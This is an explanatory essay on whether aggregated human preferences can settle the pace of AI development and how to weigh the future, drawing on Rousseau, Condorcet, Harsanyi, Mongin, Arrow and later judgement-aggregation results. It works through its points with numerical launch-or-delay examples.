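# Can combined individual preferences settle how fast to progress and how to weigh the future, and can AI be aligned to humanity as a whole?

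## What a collective will is and what it is asked to decide

A collective will is what a group wants as a group, as distinct from what each member wants alone. Political philosophers have argued over the idea since the eighteenth century, largely because they hoped it would explain how a law can bind someone who voted against it. In the twentieth century, economists took up the related problem of how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking of the options. Both problems arose again in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, once researchers asked whose intentions and values those should be.

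One proposal is that AI should be aligned to everybody's will. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the usual version of this proposal, which is that an AI serving many people should satisfy their aggregate preferences as far as it can. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) starts instead from what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown further together. Developers already use a cruder version when they train language models on human ratings of their outputs, as they commonly do. Where the raters disagree, the training reduces their conflicting ratings to a single score. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue that this combines preferences and fixes trade-offs between values that nobody has spelled out.

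Suppose an AI is meant to serve humanity as a whole and has to decide how fast powerful new technology should arrive. Some people want the cures and the wealth as soon as possible, while others would rather have ten more years of testing. The AI can't act on the instruction "serve humanity" until someone explains how to get one answer from both groups. Whoever picks a speed also decides, to some degree, how to weigh the welfare of people alive now against the welfare of people who come later.

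### Rousseau's two wills

Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguished two meanings of "what the people want" in *The Social Contract* (1762), book II, chapter 3 (available in English as Standard Ebooks' *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*). The will of all is the sum of particular wills, each aimed at a private interest, while the general will is aimed only at the common interest. Rousseau says that if we take away from the particular wills "the pluses and minuses that cancel one another", the general will remains as the sum of the differences.

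An example helps explain this cryptic recipe. Ten households around a village agree to pay for one road to the market town. Each wants the road to pass its own gate, and these conflicting wishes cancel out. All ten also want a road that stays passable in winter, and that shared wish remains. If the six households on the low eastern side instead agree beforehand to vote as a block, their private wishes no longer cancel, and the road goes east, where it floods every December. In this second case, the will of all is an eastern road, but the general will is still for one that stays passable in winter.

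Rousseau warned against block voting. His claim that the small differences add up to the general will holds only if citizens have adequate information and do not confer with one another. Once factions form, he writes, there are only as many votes as there are factions, and when one faction outweighs all the rest, the winning opinion is merely a private one. He argues that if a state must have factions, it should have many of roughly equal size.

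Scholars still disagree about what Rousseau's general will is. In *A Shared Capacity Account of Rousseau's General Will*, Hatch (2024) sorts recent readings into two camps. One identifies the general will with the outcome of a properly run vote, and the other with the common good, however the vote turns out. Hatch thinks each camp leaves half of Rousseau's text unexplained, and proposes that any will, including an individual's, needs both a conception of the good and a process for deciding how to act on it.

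Rousseau is clearer about what he wanted voters to do. In book IV, in the chapter that Standard Ebooks titles *Voting*, he holds that citizens in the assembly vote on whether a proposal conforms to the general will, not on whether they approve of it. On this view, a citizen on the losing side has made a mistake about a question that has an answer. Many readers find this hard to accept, but it changes a vote from a tally of wants to a pooling of judgements, which has its own mathematics.

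The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the central result in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out its conditions. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and the voters err independently, then the majority is right more often than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With voters who are right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. The need for independence supports Rousseau's hostility to factions, since a thousand voters who copy five leaders supply about as much evidence as the five leaders would. If each voter is instead right less than half the time, the majority is more likely to be wrong as the group grows. Nobody has shown whether people do better or worse than chance at predicting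 what a technology that does not yet exist will do.

### Adding up welfare and combining rankings

Utilitarians and designers of voting systems both start from individuals as they are, and neither needs Rousseau's idea of a common good. They apply an aggregation rule, a function that takes a list of preferences, one entry per person, and returns a single collective ranking or choice. Majority rule is one such function, and so is dictatorship, which always returns the same person's preference.

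In the utilitarian version, someone assigns each person $i$ a number $W_i(x)$ for how well that person fares under option $x$, adds the numbers, and picks the option with the highest total. The number may measure the person's welfare or how far their preferences are satisfied. In the voting version, each person only ranks the options, and a rule combines the rankings.

Suppose three people must choose between faster and slower progress. Two of them would each gain 1 unit from going faster, and the third would lose 5. Faster wins a majority vote two to one, but slower wins if gains and losses are added up, because going faster leaves the group 3 units worse off in total.

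An official needs three ballots to count the vote, but to do the sum, the official must know that the third person's loss is five times the size of another person's gain, which requires a unit of welfare that means the same thing for everybody. Measuring the third person's welfare on a scale ten times coarser would reduce the loss to half a unit, change the total from −3 to +1.5, and reverse the decision. Shifting one person's zero point doesn't change the decision, as long as the same people exist under both options, because it raises or lowers both totals equally.

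Kenneth Arrow, the economist who gave the theory of collective choice its modern form, doubted that there could be a common unit for comparing different people's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) quotes him as saying that it "seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. He granted, for the sake of argument, that preferences might differ in strength and that someone might measure them. But he objected that no fact determines how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh another person's opposite one.

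An obvious way to create a common unit is to score everyone's favourite outcome as 1 and everyone's least favourite as 0. The scores can then be added, but someone content with cheap food and someone satisfied only by caviar count as equally well off when each gets what they want, although the second costs far more to please. Measuring resources, or what people are able to do and be, avoids some of that trouble, but it relies less on what people say they want, which was the basis of the original approach's appeal.

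Rankings avoid the problem of units by ignoring how strong each preference is. In the example, this lets two people with little at stake outvote one with a great deal. (With three or more options, majorities can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.) The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey proved that weighted voting fixes the first problem. If each voter's weight is proportional to what he or she stands to gain or lose, the vote picks the option with the highest total. In the example, the weights would be 1, 1 and 5, and slower would win by five to two. But setting those weights requires comparing one person's stakes with another's, and Arrow thought nobody could use such comparisons.

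Both methods yield a will of all when they combine private preferences, but the result depends on what people are asked. The same majority rule can count answers to "Which option do you want?" or "Which option would be best for everyone?", and only a vote on the second question resembles Rousseau's assembly. Anyone who wants an AI to follow humanity's will has to decide what to ask people as well as how to count the answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly object that the preferences researchers elicit, once combined, may not reflect people's welfare or what people could justifiably accept.

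### Goals, policies and what stays in dispute

People who talk about "human values" often fail to distinguish goals from policies. A goal here is an outcome someone values, such as fewer deaths from cancer, while a policy is a course of action, such as delaying a launch by ten years. Nearly everyone shares a great many goals, but that does not mean a collective will mostly exists already.

A town council's debate about a speed limit shows why that is too hasty. The council is considering lowering the limit on the high street from 30 miles an hour to 20. A nurse, a bus driver and a shopkeeper all care about the town's health, safety and prosperity. The nurse wants 20 because she expects fewer crashes and more people on foot. The bus driver weighs the three goals exactly as she does, but he expects impatient drivers to cut through the lanes beside the school, so he wants to keep 30 and build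 more crossings. The shopkeeper fully agrees with the nurse's forecast but wants to keep 30 because he would accept a few more injuries for the sake of passing trade.

The nurse and the bus driver have a residual disagreement, meaning a disagreement about what to do that remains after people's values have converged. Traffic data might help them resolve it, but more talk about what matters will not. The nurse and the shopkeeper share a list of goals but not the rates at which they would trade one goal for another, and their values have not converged until they agree on those rates. The bus driver and the shopkeeper would vote the same way despite agreeing about little, and a vote count would not show any of these differences.

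The political scientists Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) similarly treat values, beliefs and preferences as separate things on which people can agree or differ. The economist McMurray contrasts models in which voters pursue fixed private tastes with what he calls a common interest paradigm, in which voters all want what is best for the group but can still take opposite sides because they disagree about what a policy will do. He thinks the second view fits much voting behaviour better, and cites wealthy people who vote for redistribution to the poor.

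Hatch's account of the general will also supports this conclusion. If a will consists of a conception of the good and a process for acting on it, then a humanity that agreed on every goal would still lack the process, and so would have no way of choosing between 20 and 30.

### Why the speed of progress is a hard test

People can disagree on many subjects without harm because each can go their own way. Amartya Sen, a leading theorist of collective choice, argued that everyone should have a personal sphere of such choices, such as which side to sleep on. The pace of a powerful technology is more like a tax rate, because citizens prefer different rates but all live under the same one. Some communities adopt a technology more slowly than others, but a village that refuses AI still lives with its effects on wages, on war and on the risk of a catastrophe that crosses borders.

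Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose having many AI systems, each following norms that the people concerned have agreed on for its role, instead of trying to align one powerful AI with humanity at large. For a tutor or a medical assistant, that seems a better plan than a single global average. But people who use many differently governed systems still share one overall rate of change, which someone or something will determine.

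There is also no neutral fallback for when people fail to agree. In many collective decisions, an assembly can require a large majority for change and otherwise leave things alone. Criminal juries work roughly this way, and most people accept the tilt toward acquittal because they accept the presumption of innocence. It is unclear what leaving things alone would mean for the speed of progress, because a government that passes no law and an AI that holds back a cure it could deliver could both claim to have done nothing. The government leaves the pace to companies and their investors, and the AI leaves patients to die of the disease.

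The choice of default can decide the outcome. Suppose 58% of people want to go slower and 42% want to go faster. With these same votes, development goes ahead at full speed if slowing down requires a two-thirds majority, but waits if going ahead requires one. A simple majority rule would treat the options evenly, but it would let 51% impose a possibly irreversible risk, or a long and possibly fatal delay, on the other 49%.

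Rousseau's chapter on voting, in the Standard Ebooks edition, gives two rules for setting the size of a majority, but they are of limited help here. A graver question should be decided by a majority closer to unanimity, while a more urgent one can be decided by a smaller margin, down to a single vote. He meant people to combine the rules, and for most business they can. But the pace of AI development may well be both grave and urgent, in which case the first rule would require near-unanimity and the second would allow a small majority to decide quickly.

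The harms and benefits also fall on different people at different times. An eighty-year-old woman with heart disease may live to see a treatment if progress is fast, but not if it is slow. Her five-year-old great-grandson can wait for the treatment, and he would live with the results of a mistake for decades. Rousseau's method works badly when people differ in this way. He expected citizens to find the common interest by imagining how a general law would affect them, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Jacques Rousseau* observes that this works only where citizens' situations are substantially similar. People divided by wealth, occupation or culture can consider their own case honestly and still learn little about anyone else's. The same is true of people of different ages when they are deciding how fast to progress.

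Some of the people with most at stake do not exist yet, so they cannot state their preferences. A standard aggregation rule takes a fixed list of individuals, but the choice of how fast to progress helps determine who will ever be on that list.

Someone who wanted to build a collective will and put the question of speed to it would therefore have a good deal of work to do, roughly in this order:

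1. Get from goals to policies, by finding out what people who want the same outcomes expect each course of action to bring about.
2. Choose a rule for combining what people want, and accept the defects that come with it.
3. Collect judgements from a large population in a form that an AI system can learn from.
4. Weigh the future, which means deciding whether to discount later benefits and whether people who may never exist count at all.
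5. Set a speed for AI development in the light of those weights and of the best available estimates of the risks.
6. Extrapolate, that is, work out what people would want with more knowledge and reflection, and see how much of the disagreement goes away.
7. Act on whatever disagreement remains, since the technology will arrive at some speed or other whether or not people have finished arguing.

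## Moving from shared goals to a shared policy

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) argued that adding up everybody's welfare follows from a few modest principles, and so is less arbitrary than it can look. He assumed that each person, and whoever chooses for society, ranks risky options by expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and summing the results. He also required the social ranking to respect the Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too, and if everyone is indifferent between them, society should be as well.

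Let $p(x)$ be the probability that an option leads to outcome $x$, and let $u_i(x)$ be the utility of that outcome for person $i$. Person $i$'s expected utility is then $\sum_x p(x)\,u_i(x)$. Harsanyi proved that the social utility function $u_0$ must have the form

$$u_0(x) = a_1u_1(x) + a_2u_2(x) + \dots + a_nu_n(x) + b,$$

where the $a$'s are fixed weights, one per person, and $b$ is a constant that makes no difference to any choice.

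The proof starts from the Pareto principle, which implies that two options have the same social value if they give every person the same expected utility. The social value of an option therefore depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. For a fair coin toss between two options, each person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities for the two options, and the social value is the average of the two options' social values. Only a weighted sum of individual utilities (plus a constant) preserves these averages for every mixture of options. The proof does not determine the weights, so Arrow's doubts about comparing one person's utility with another's still apply.

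*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) points out that Harsanyi's framework lets people have different preferences but assumes that they all face the same lotteries and agree on the probabilities, which is why $p(x)$ has no subscript $i$. The paper finds this rather restrictive, since everyone wants peace and prosperity but people have very different views about how to achieve them. Once each person has a separate $p_i$, Harsanyi's theorem no longer determines which probabilities society should use.

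### One goal and three policies

Suppose everyone values the possible outcomes of a powerful AI system identically. A safe launch is worth 1, a catastrophe 0, and never launching 0.3. A ten-year delay reduces the value of a safe launch by a tenth, to 0.9. People disagree only about how likely a catastrophe is.

| Group | Risk now | Risk after delay | Value of launching now | Value of delay | Value of never launching |
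|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 2% | **0.95** | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| B | 80% | 10% | 0.20 | **0.81** | 0.30 |
| C | 90% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.18 | **0.30** |

Each value is the worth of a safe launch multiplied by the chance that the launch is safe. For B, a delay is worth 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Group A therefore wants to launch now, B wants to wait ten years, and C wants nobody to ever launch, even though all three would sign the same statement of goals.

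With these values, anyone who puts the present risk below 10% should launch at once, because even a delay that removed all the danger would be worth only 0.9. Anyone who expects the risk to stay above two-thirds after ten years should prefer never launching to waiting. B and C are only ten percentage points apart on how dangerous the system is today, but seventy points apart on what a decade of safety work would achieve. If C adopted B's view of the safety work and changed no other opinion, C would also support a delay.

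### Agreement for incompatible reasons

People can also agree on a policy while agreeing about little else. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler describe two gentlemen who arrange to fight a duel at dawn, though either can back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5. A gentleman who gives himself a chance $p$ of winning expects $p - 5(1-p)$ from the duel, so he prefers to fight only if $p$ is above five-sixths. Both prefer to fight, so their estimates of their own chances add up to more than five-thirds, and at least one of them is badly wrong. The Pareto principle still ranks the duel above no duel, because both men do.

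This is spurious unanimity, in which people agree on an action because they hold beliefs that cannot all be true. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society should not use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, but they do not conclude that the duel should not take place.

The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin introduced the term in a 1997 paper and used it more broadly, for any preference that people share for conflicting reasons. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) imagines a poor country, L, whose people are considering a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. One group expects the bridge to bring in many foreign goods and techniques, and welcomes the end of a way of life it considers backward. The other group loves that way of life and expects the bridge to add a little convenience without disturbing it. Everyone wants the bridge, and an international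 organisation is eager to pay for it once the people of L agree, but Mongin thinks their agreement gives the organisation no reason to build it.

He argues that a bare preference isn't a reason. If the organisation relies only on the people of L, it has to take its reasons from theirs, and the two groups have opposing reasons. It would need a principle for choosing between the groups, which the Pareto principle does not provide. By the same argument, it has no reason to reject the bridge either.

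Someone might object that the people of L are entitled to a bridge if they all want one. Mongin treats this as a separate principle, about the authority of citizens to make political decisions, and he doesn't think spurious unanimity invalidates it. An AI could respect that authority and build the bridge, but it could not infer from the vote that the bridge would serve what the people of L care about.

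Such cases are not rare. Mongin shows, within standard expected utility theory, that if two people assign different probabilities to events and rank at least one pair of outcomes in opposite ways, they will agree on infinitely many choices for opposite reasons. *Philippe Mongin*, a memorial article, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war when both are confident.

A technological race can work in the same way. Two rival developers each value winning at 1, losing at −2 and having no race at 0. Each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, so each expects 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 from racing and prefers to race. Now let both use one shared probability $p$ that the first developer wins. Their expected gains add up to

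$$[p - 2(1-p)] + [(1-p) - 2p] = -1.$$

The total is −1 whatever $p$ is, so under any shared forecast at least one developer expects to lose by racing. An observer with no idea who is ahead would set $p$ at 50% and expect each developer to lose half a unit.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose that a unanimous preference should count only if some single belief would justify it for everyone. The race fails this test because each developer needs a chance of winning above two-thirds, and under any single belief their chances add up to one. A trade between someone who likes wine and someone who likes beer passes, since tastes cannot be wrong. Groups A and B disagree enormously about the present risk, but their shared preference for a delay over never launching also passes, because A would still have that preference if it adopted B's estimates.

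### Pooling beliefs and values separately

Perhaps society should combine people's beliefs into one forecast and their values into one set of utilities before working out what to do. Gilboa and his co-authors cite an early case for this from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. He noticed in 1968 that every expert on a panel may prefer one option even though another has higher expected utility under the experts' average probabilities and average utilities, and he thought the panel should choose by the averages.

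Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that the plan conflicts with the Pareto principle. They imposed these conditions:

- The group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs.
- The group's values depend only on its members' values.
- The rule for combining beliefs respects unanimity.
- The procedure as a whole guarantees a Pareto-optimal choice.

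The only procedures for combining beliefs that meet all four conditions are dictatorial ones.

Averaging the two developers' forecasts gives each a 50% chance of winning the race. If their interests count equally, the group expects a total of −1 and rejects a race that both members want. Using the first developer's forecast instead leaves the total at −1, because the first then expects 0.4 and the second −1.4. To endorse the race on that forecast, the group must also give the first developer's interests more than three and a half times the weight of the second's. Respecting the developers' agreement therefore pushes the group toward adopting one member's forecast and favoring that member's interests.

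Mongin argues that proofs of this kind depend on applying the Pareto principle to both genuine and spurious agreement. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore apply the principle only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. They prove that society's utility function is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and that its probabilities are a weighted sum of individual probabilities, with weights that add up to one. Society therefore needs one set of weights for people's interests and another for their forecasts, and the theorem doesn't determine either set.

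The economist Peter Hammond and others in what Mongin calls the ex post school propose another solution, which is to apply the Pareto principle only to final outcomes and let the social observer weigh those outcomes with its own probabilities. Mongin complains that they never say where these probabilities should come from. This omission matters a good deal for A, B and C because they have already agreed on the value of every outcome, so whoever supplies the probabilities chooses the policy.

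### When the goals really are identical

The race and the duel both involve opposed interests, so a defender of collective wills might reply that the difficulty disappears when people have identical goals and only their forecasts need combining. Mathematically, this is right. If everyone has the same utility function, averaging their beliefs and then calculating an expected utility gives the same result as averaging their individual expected utilities. An option that everyone prefers to another therefore also has the higher average expected utility, so Hylland and Zeckhauser's conflict cannot arise.

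With equal weights for A, B and C, this method gives a risk of about 58% for launching now and 31% after the delay. Launching now is then worth 0.42, the delay 0.62, and never launching 0.30, so the collective waits ten years. Moderate changes in the weights would not change this decision. If B and C shared the remaining weight equally, A would need about 84% of the total for an immediate launch to win. If A and B shared the remainder equally, C would need about 82% for never launching to win.

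The choice of average can matter more. Suppose two forecasters put the chance that a claim is true at 10% and 90%. Both then see evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true. If they average first, they get 50%, and the evidence raises it to 80%. If each updates first, they arrive at about 31% and 97%, which average to 64%. A group that takes simple averages will therefore reach different beliefs depending on whether it averages before or after updating on the evidence.

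Geometric averaging, which in a yes-or-no case amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds, gives 80% in either order. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) proves that, given continuity and a minimal form of the Pareto principle, a group can both satisfy expected utility theory and update properly on evidence only if it combines values by a weighted sum and beliefs geometrically.

For A, B and C, the geometric average also favours a delay. But suppose two forecasters share the same utilities, put the risk of an immediate launch at 30% and 99%, and must either launch now or never launch. The simple average is 64.5%, which makes launching worth about 0.36 and better than never launching. The geometric average is about 87%, which makes launching worth 0.13, so the group never launches. Even though the forecasters agree about goals, the technical choice between two kinds of average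 decides whether they launch.

No kind of average can recover information that people have but do not share. Mongin gives the example of an urn of black balls with a few white ones, say one in a hundred. Two people each draw a ball privately and put it back, and an observer asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is even. Both drew white, but each thinks the other probably drew black, so each reports a 1% chance that the total is even. Any sensible average of the two reports is also 1%. But the observer can work out that only someone who drew white would give such a low answer, so both drew white and the total is certainly even.

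If the two people heard each other's answers, they would both reach the same conclusion. This suggests that a population should exchange evidence before anyone averages its beliefs. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related criticism of the restricted Pareto condition: it can require society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would drop after adequately pooling their private information. A planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition would already know enough to pool that information for them.

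Some theorists prefer not to reduce the disagreement to a single number. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), society keeps a set of beliefs, each a weighted average of its members' beliefs. If the set for A, B and C includes each group's own estimates, a delay may be worth as little as 0.18 and an immediate launch as little as 0.10. A society that judged each policy by its worst case would then choose never to launch, which is worth a certain 0.30, whereas simple averaging recommended a delay.

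Letting people hold a set of possible probabilities instead of a single one doesn't necessarily make compromise easier. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that a counterpart of the Pareto principle is then incompatible with respecting people's tastes, even if everyone holds the same set.

So the reply succeeds in a limited sense, because when goals are identical, pooled beliefs yield a policy without overriding any unanimous preference. But A still expects to lose 0.07 by waiting, and C expects to lose 0.12. They might accept the delay as a bargain or out of respect for the procedure. They would agree with it only if they thought the pooled forecast was better than their own, and for that they would need a reason to trust the other groups' judgement about a technology that nobody has launched yet.

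### Majorities that accept the reasons and reject the conclusion

Committees usually vote yes or no on a series of questions rather than exchange probabilities. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) showed that this can leave a group with contradictory views even if each member's views are consistent. Suppose A, B and C each send one delegate to a council that has resolved to delay a launch if and only if launching now would be too dangerous and ten years of work would make a launch safe enough.

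| Delegate | Too dangerous now? | Safe enough after ten years? | Delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | yes | no |
| B | yes | yes | yes |
| C | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each delegate is consistent, but the council accepts both premises by two votes to one and rejects the conclusion that follows from them by the same margin. It delays if it decides by voting on the premises, but not if it votes only on the conclusion. Rejecting the delay still leaves it without a policy, because A wants to launch sooner and C never wants to launch.

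Legal scholars first noticed the pattern in courts with several judges. On a panel of three, two judges may find that a contract was valid and a different pair may find that the defendant breached it, so only one judge finds the defendant liable.

List and Pettit proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. They required a rule to accept any combination of consistent individual judgements, treat all members alike, and decide every proposition by the same method, using only the members' verdicts on that proposition. They also required the collective judgements to be complete and consistent, and to include whatever follows logically from them. No rule meets all these requirements once the questions include two independent propositions, their conjunction and its negation.

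Groups can avoid these contradictions by giving something up. They can appoint a person to settle them, which makes the members less equal. They can also vote on the premises and let logic settle the rest, provided they agree on which propositions are the premises. Some groups may be lucky in how their members disagree. Majority voting gives consistent results for an odd number of people if they can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who answer yes are all on one side. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. A, B and C cannot form such a line. B is the only supporter of delay and so has to stand at one end. Whoever stands next to B then separates B from the third delegate, and those two form the majority on one of the premises.

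A yes-or-no vote on premises doesn't show how sure the council should be, though this method may look more rational because it commits the council to its own reasons. Suppose each delegate is right about each premise 60% of the time, all errors are independent, and each premise had an even chance of being true before the vote. A two-to-one majority then makes each premise 60% likely, but both together only 36% likely. The council would have good evidence for each premise and still be wrong to act on the conclusion. With the other assumptions unchanged, delegates must be right about 71% of the time before two such majorities make the conclusion more likely than not.

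In another example from List and Pettit, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the guard would be effective and that the loss of pay is bearable, but all three workers oppose the sacrifice because each denies a different premise. Mongin (2008) connects this problem to his earlier work. He weakens the requirement that each proposition be decided on its own, finds that dictatorship still follows, and attributes this to the principle that society must preserve unanimous judgements.

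### Where residual disagreement comes from

A person's vote on a policy reflects both their forecasts and their values. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish combining different values, combining possible outcomes under uncertainty, and combining the views of different people. They argue that AI developers cannot avoid the moral questions in the first two tasks by combining people's views instead. Asking people what they want only moves those questions elsewhere, often to where they are harder to see. A developer who asked A, B and C for their favourite policy would get three different answers and might well conclude that their values conflict.

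Some of the remaining disagreement is about facts. B and C differ mainly over what ten years of safety work would achieve, and more knowledge could in principle settle that. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, treats much apparent moral disagreement as factual. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different social consequences. Other disputes come from errors in reasoning that people would recognise if shown them. But the best evidence about what ten years of safety work can achieve comes from doing it, and A, B and C have to choose a policy before then.

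People may also start with different priors, the probabilities they hold before seeing the evidence. Suppose A's 5% and B's 80% are their priors for the risk of catastrophe from launching now. A's odds of catastrophe are 1 to 19 and B's are 4 to 1, so B's odds are 76 times as high. If both interpret new evidence in the same way, it multiplies their odds by the same factor, so B's odds remain 76 times as high.

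Enough evidence can still bring them to the same policy. Evidence that was 36 times as likely if the system were safe as if it were unsafe would lower B's probability that it is unsafe to 10%, at which point B would see no gain in waiting. Weak evidence would leave each group roughly where it started. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior and their updated probabilities are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. This is not guaranteed if their priors differ.

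People with identical forecasts can still disagree because their attitudes to risk differ. In expected utility theory, valuing never launching at 0.3 means accepting a gamble on launching only if it has more than a 30% chance of being safe. Another person could share all of B's forecasts and B's ranking of safety first, never launching second and catastrophe last, but refuse to gamble at less than 85%. This person values never launching at 0.85 and so prefers it to B's delay, which is worth 0.81. No discovery about AI would show that either threshold was wrong, though perfect foresight would make the dispute irrelevant because nobody would be gambling.

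Two people can also value the same things but weigh them differently. Suppose both put the risk of catastrophe at 20% now and 5% after ten years, so that launching now is worth 0.80 to each. One thinks the delay loses a tenth of the value, which makes waiting worth 0.855, so he would rather wait. The other thinks it loses a fifth, which makes waiting worth only 0.76, so she would rather launch. An old patient and a young one may well differ in this way. They could learn from research how many people would die during the delay, but not how much those deaths should count against a lower risk of catastrophe. Like the nurse and the shopkeeper in the speed-limit debate, they do not have a residual disagreement in the strict sense. But a survey in which people only listed their goals would miss the difference.

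Mongin has a version of the bridge story in which differing weights produce agreement instead. Everyone in L knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make poor people more comfortable. The cynics want the first effect and dislike the second, while the sentimentalists want the second and regret the first. Each group thinks the good outweighs the bad, so both support the bridge. They agree on the facts, so more knowledge would not bring their reasons closer together.

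Finally, people's goals may agree only in form. In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant mocks this sort of harmony by citing King Francis I of France, who supposedly pledged to want whatever the Emperor Charles V wanted, when both wanted Milan. Kant also observes that people's rules for pursuing happiness fall under a "common title" without being the same. Likewise, the two developers in the race could both list "to win" as a goal, and the duellists could both list "to survive". More knowledge would not reconcile any of them. If the weaker duellist knew his odds, he would have reason to stay at home, which would end the agreement to fight but leave the two men's interests as opposed as before.

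Agreement on broader ideals may hide the same problem for longer. Forethought argues that people with very different outlooks now agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of satisfied preferences can both support a cure for malaria. With far more advanced technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss, which the second might consider a poor life because it leaves a person few meaningful preferences to satisfy.

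Better information can therefore end agreements as well as disagreements. If the people of L in Mongin's original story learned how much traffic the bridge would carry, one of the two groups would lose its reason for wanting it.

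## Choosing a rule to combine people's rankings

People who can't agree on a forecast can still vote on policies. Suppose three equally large groups, A, B and C, use their own estimates to rank launching now, delaying and never launching. A ranks them in that order. B ranks delaying first and launching now last. C ranks never launching first and launching now last.

Pairwise majority voting holds a separate vote between each pair of policies. B and C together choose a delay over launching now, and A and B together choose a delay over never launching. A delay is the Condorcet winner because it beats both alternatives. Nobody has to state a probability to reach this result.

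Plurality voting, in which the option with the most first choices wins, would produce a three-way tie that a small imbalance could break. If A had 34% of the voters and B and C had 33% each, launching now would win, although 66% of voters consider it the worst option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this pattern of rankings to illustrate a weakness of plurality voting.

### When the median voter settles the speed

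The pairwise votes produce a clear winner because the policies lie on a line from no delay to endless delay, and each group likes a policy less the further it is from the group's favourite. Such preferences are called single-peaked because a graph of how much someone likes each option rises to one peak and falls on either side. The Scottish economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line, one option beats all the others. It is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other.

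Suppose seven citizens want delays of 0, 0, 3, 8, 15, 40 and 100 years. Eight years wins a majority vote against any other delay. The four citizens who want eight years or less vote for it over any longer delay, and the four who want eight or more vote for it over any shorter one.

Citizens also have no reason to lie if the rule is to take the median of the delays they name. The citizen who wants 15 years wouldn't change the median by asking for 100. If he asked for no delay, the median would drop from eight years to three, which he likes less. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that median schemes give people no reason to lie whenever preferences are single-peaked.

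This is about as good as voting on speed can get, but the median ignores how much people care. If the two citizens who want no delay are dying of a disease that the technology might cure, the median is still a delay of eight years.

Majority voting can work even if preferences aren't perfectly single-peaked. Sen proved in 1966 that it is enough for any three options to include one that nobody ranks last, one that nobody ranks first, or one that nobody ranks in the middle. Here nobody ranks a delay last. Some theorists hope that discussion can bring preferences closer to single-peaked by getting people to see an issue along one shared dimension. Deliberative opinion polls, which question people before and after group discussion, have produced results consistent with this hope, but the evidence is incomplete, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

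### One changed forecast, and no winner

Now suppose C's members change their minds about what a delay would do. They put the risk of catastrophe at 75% today and 90% after ten years, because they expect less careful developers to get ahead in the meantime. A and B keep their old estimates, and all three groups value every outcome as they did before.

| Group | Launching now | Delay | Never launching | Ranking |
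|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.95** | 0.88 | 0.30 | now, delay, never |
| B | 0.20 | **0.81** | 0.30 | delay, never, now |
| C | 0.25 | 0.09 | **0.30** | never, now, delay |

A and C now prefer launching immediately to a delay. A and B still prefer a delay to never launching, and B and C still prefer never launching to launching immediately. Each policy beats one alternative and loses to the other by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

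A cycle can arise even when interests don't conflict. These groups share one goal, and each ballot is an honest opinion about how to reach it, which is what Rousseau wanted from his citizens. A right answer may well exist, but the vote doesn't reveal it. If B is right about the risks, for example, everyone would be better off waiting.

A three-person cycle is also not single-peaked under any other ordering of the options along the line. When preferences are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle one of three options last, but in a cycle every option is somebody's last choice. Morreau (2014) leaves checking this result as an exercise in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*.

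According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, single-peaked preferences arise naturally when everybody cares about the same feature of the options, such as the cost of a public project. A, B and C all care about the same feature, the chance of a good outcome, but C thinks this chance is lowest in the middle of the line. Anyone who believes that a half-hearted slowdown is worse than either racing or stopping will also rank the middle policy last.

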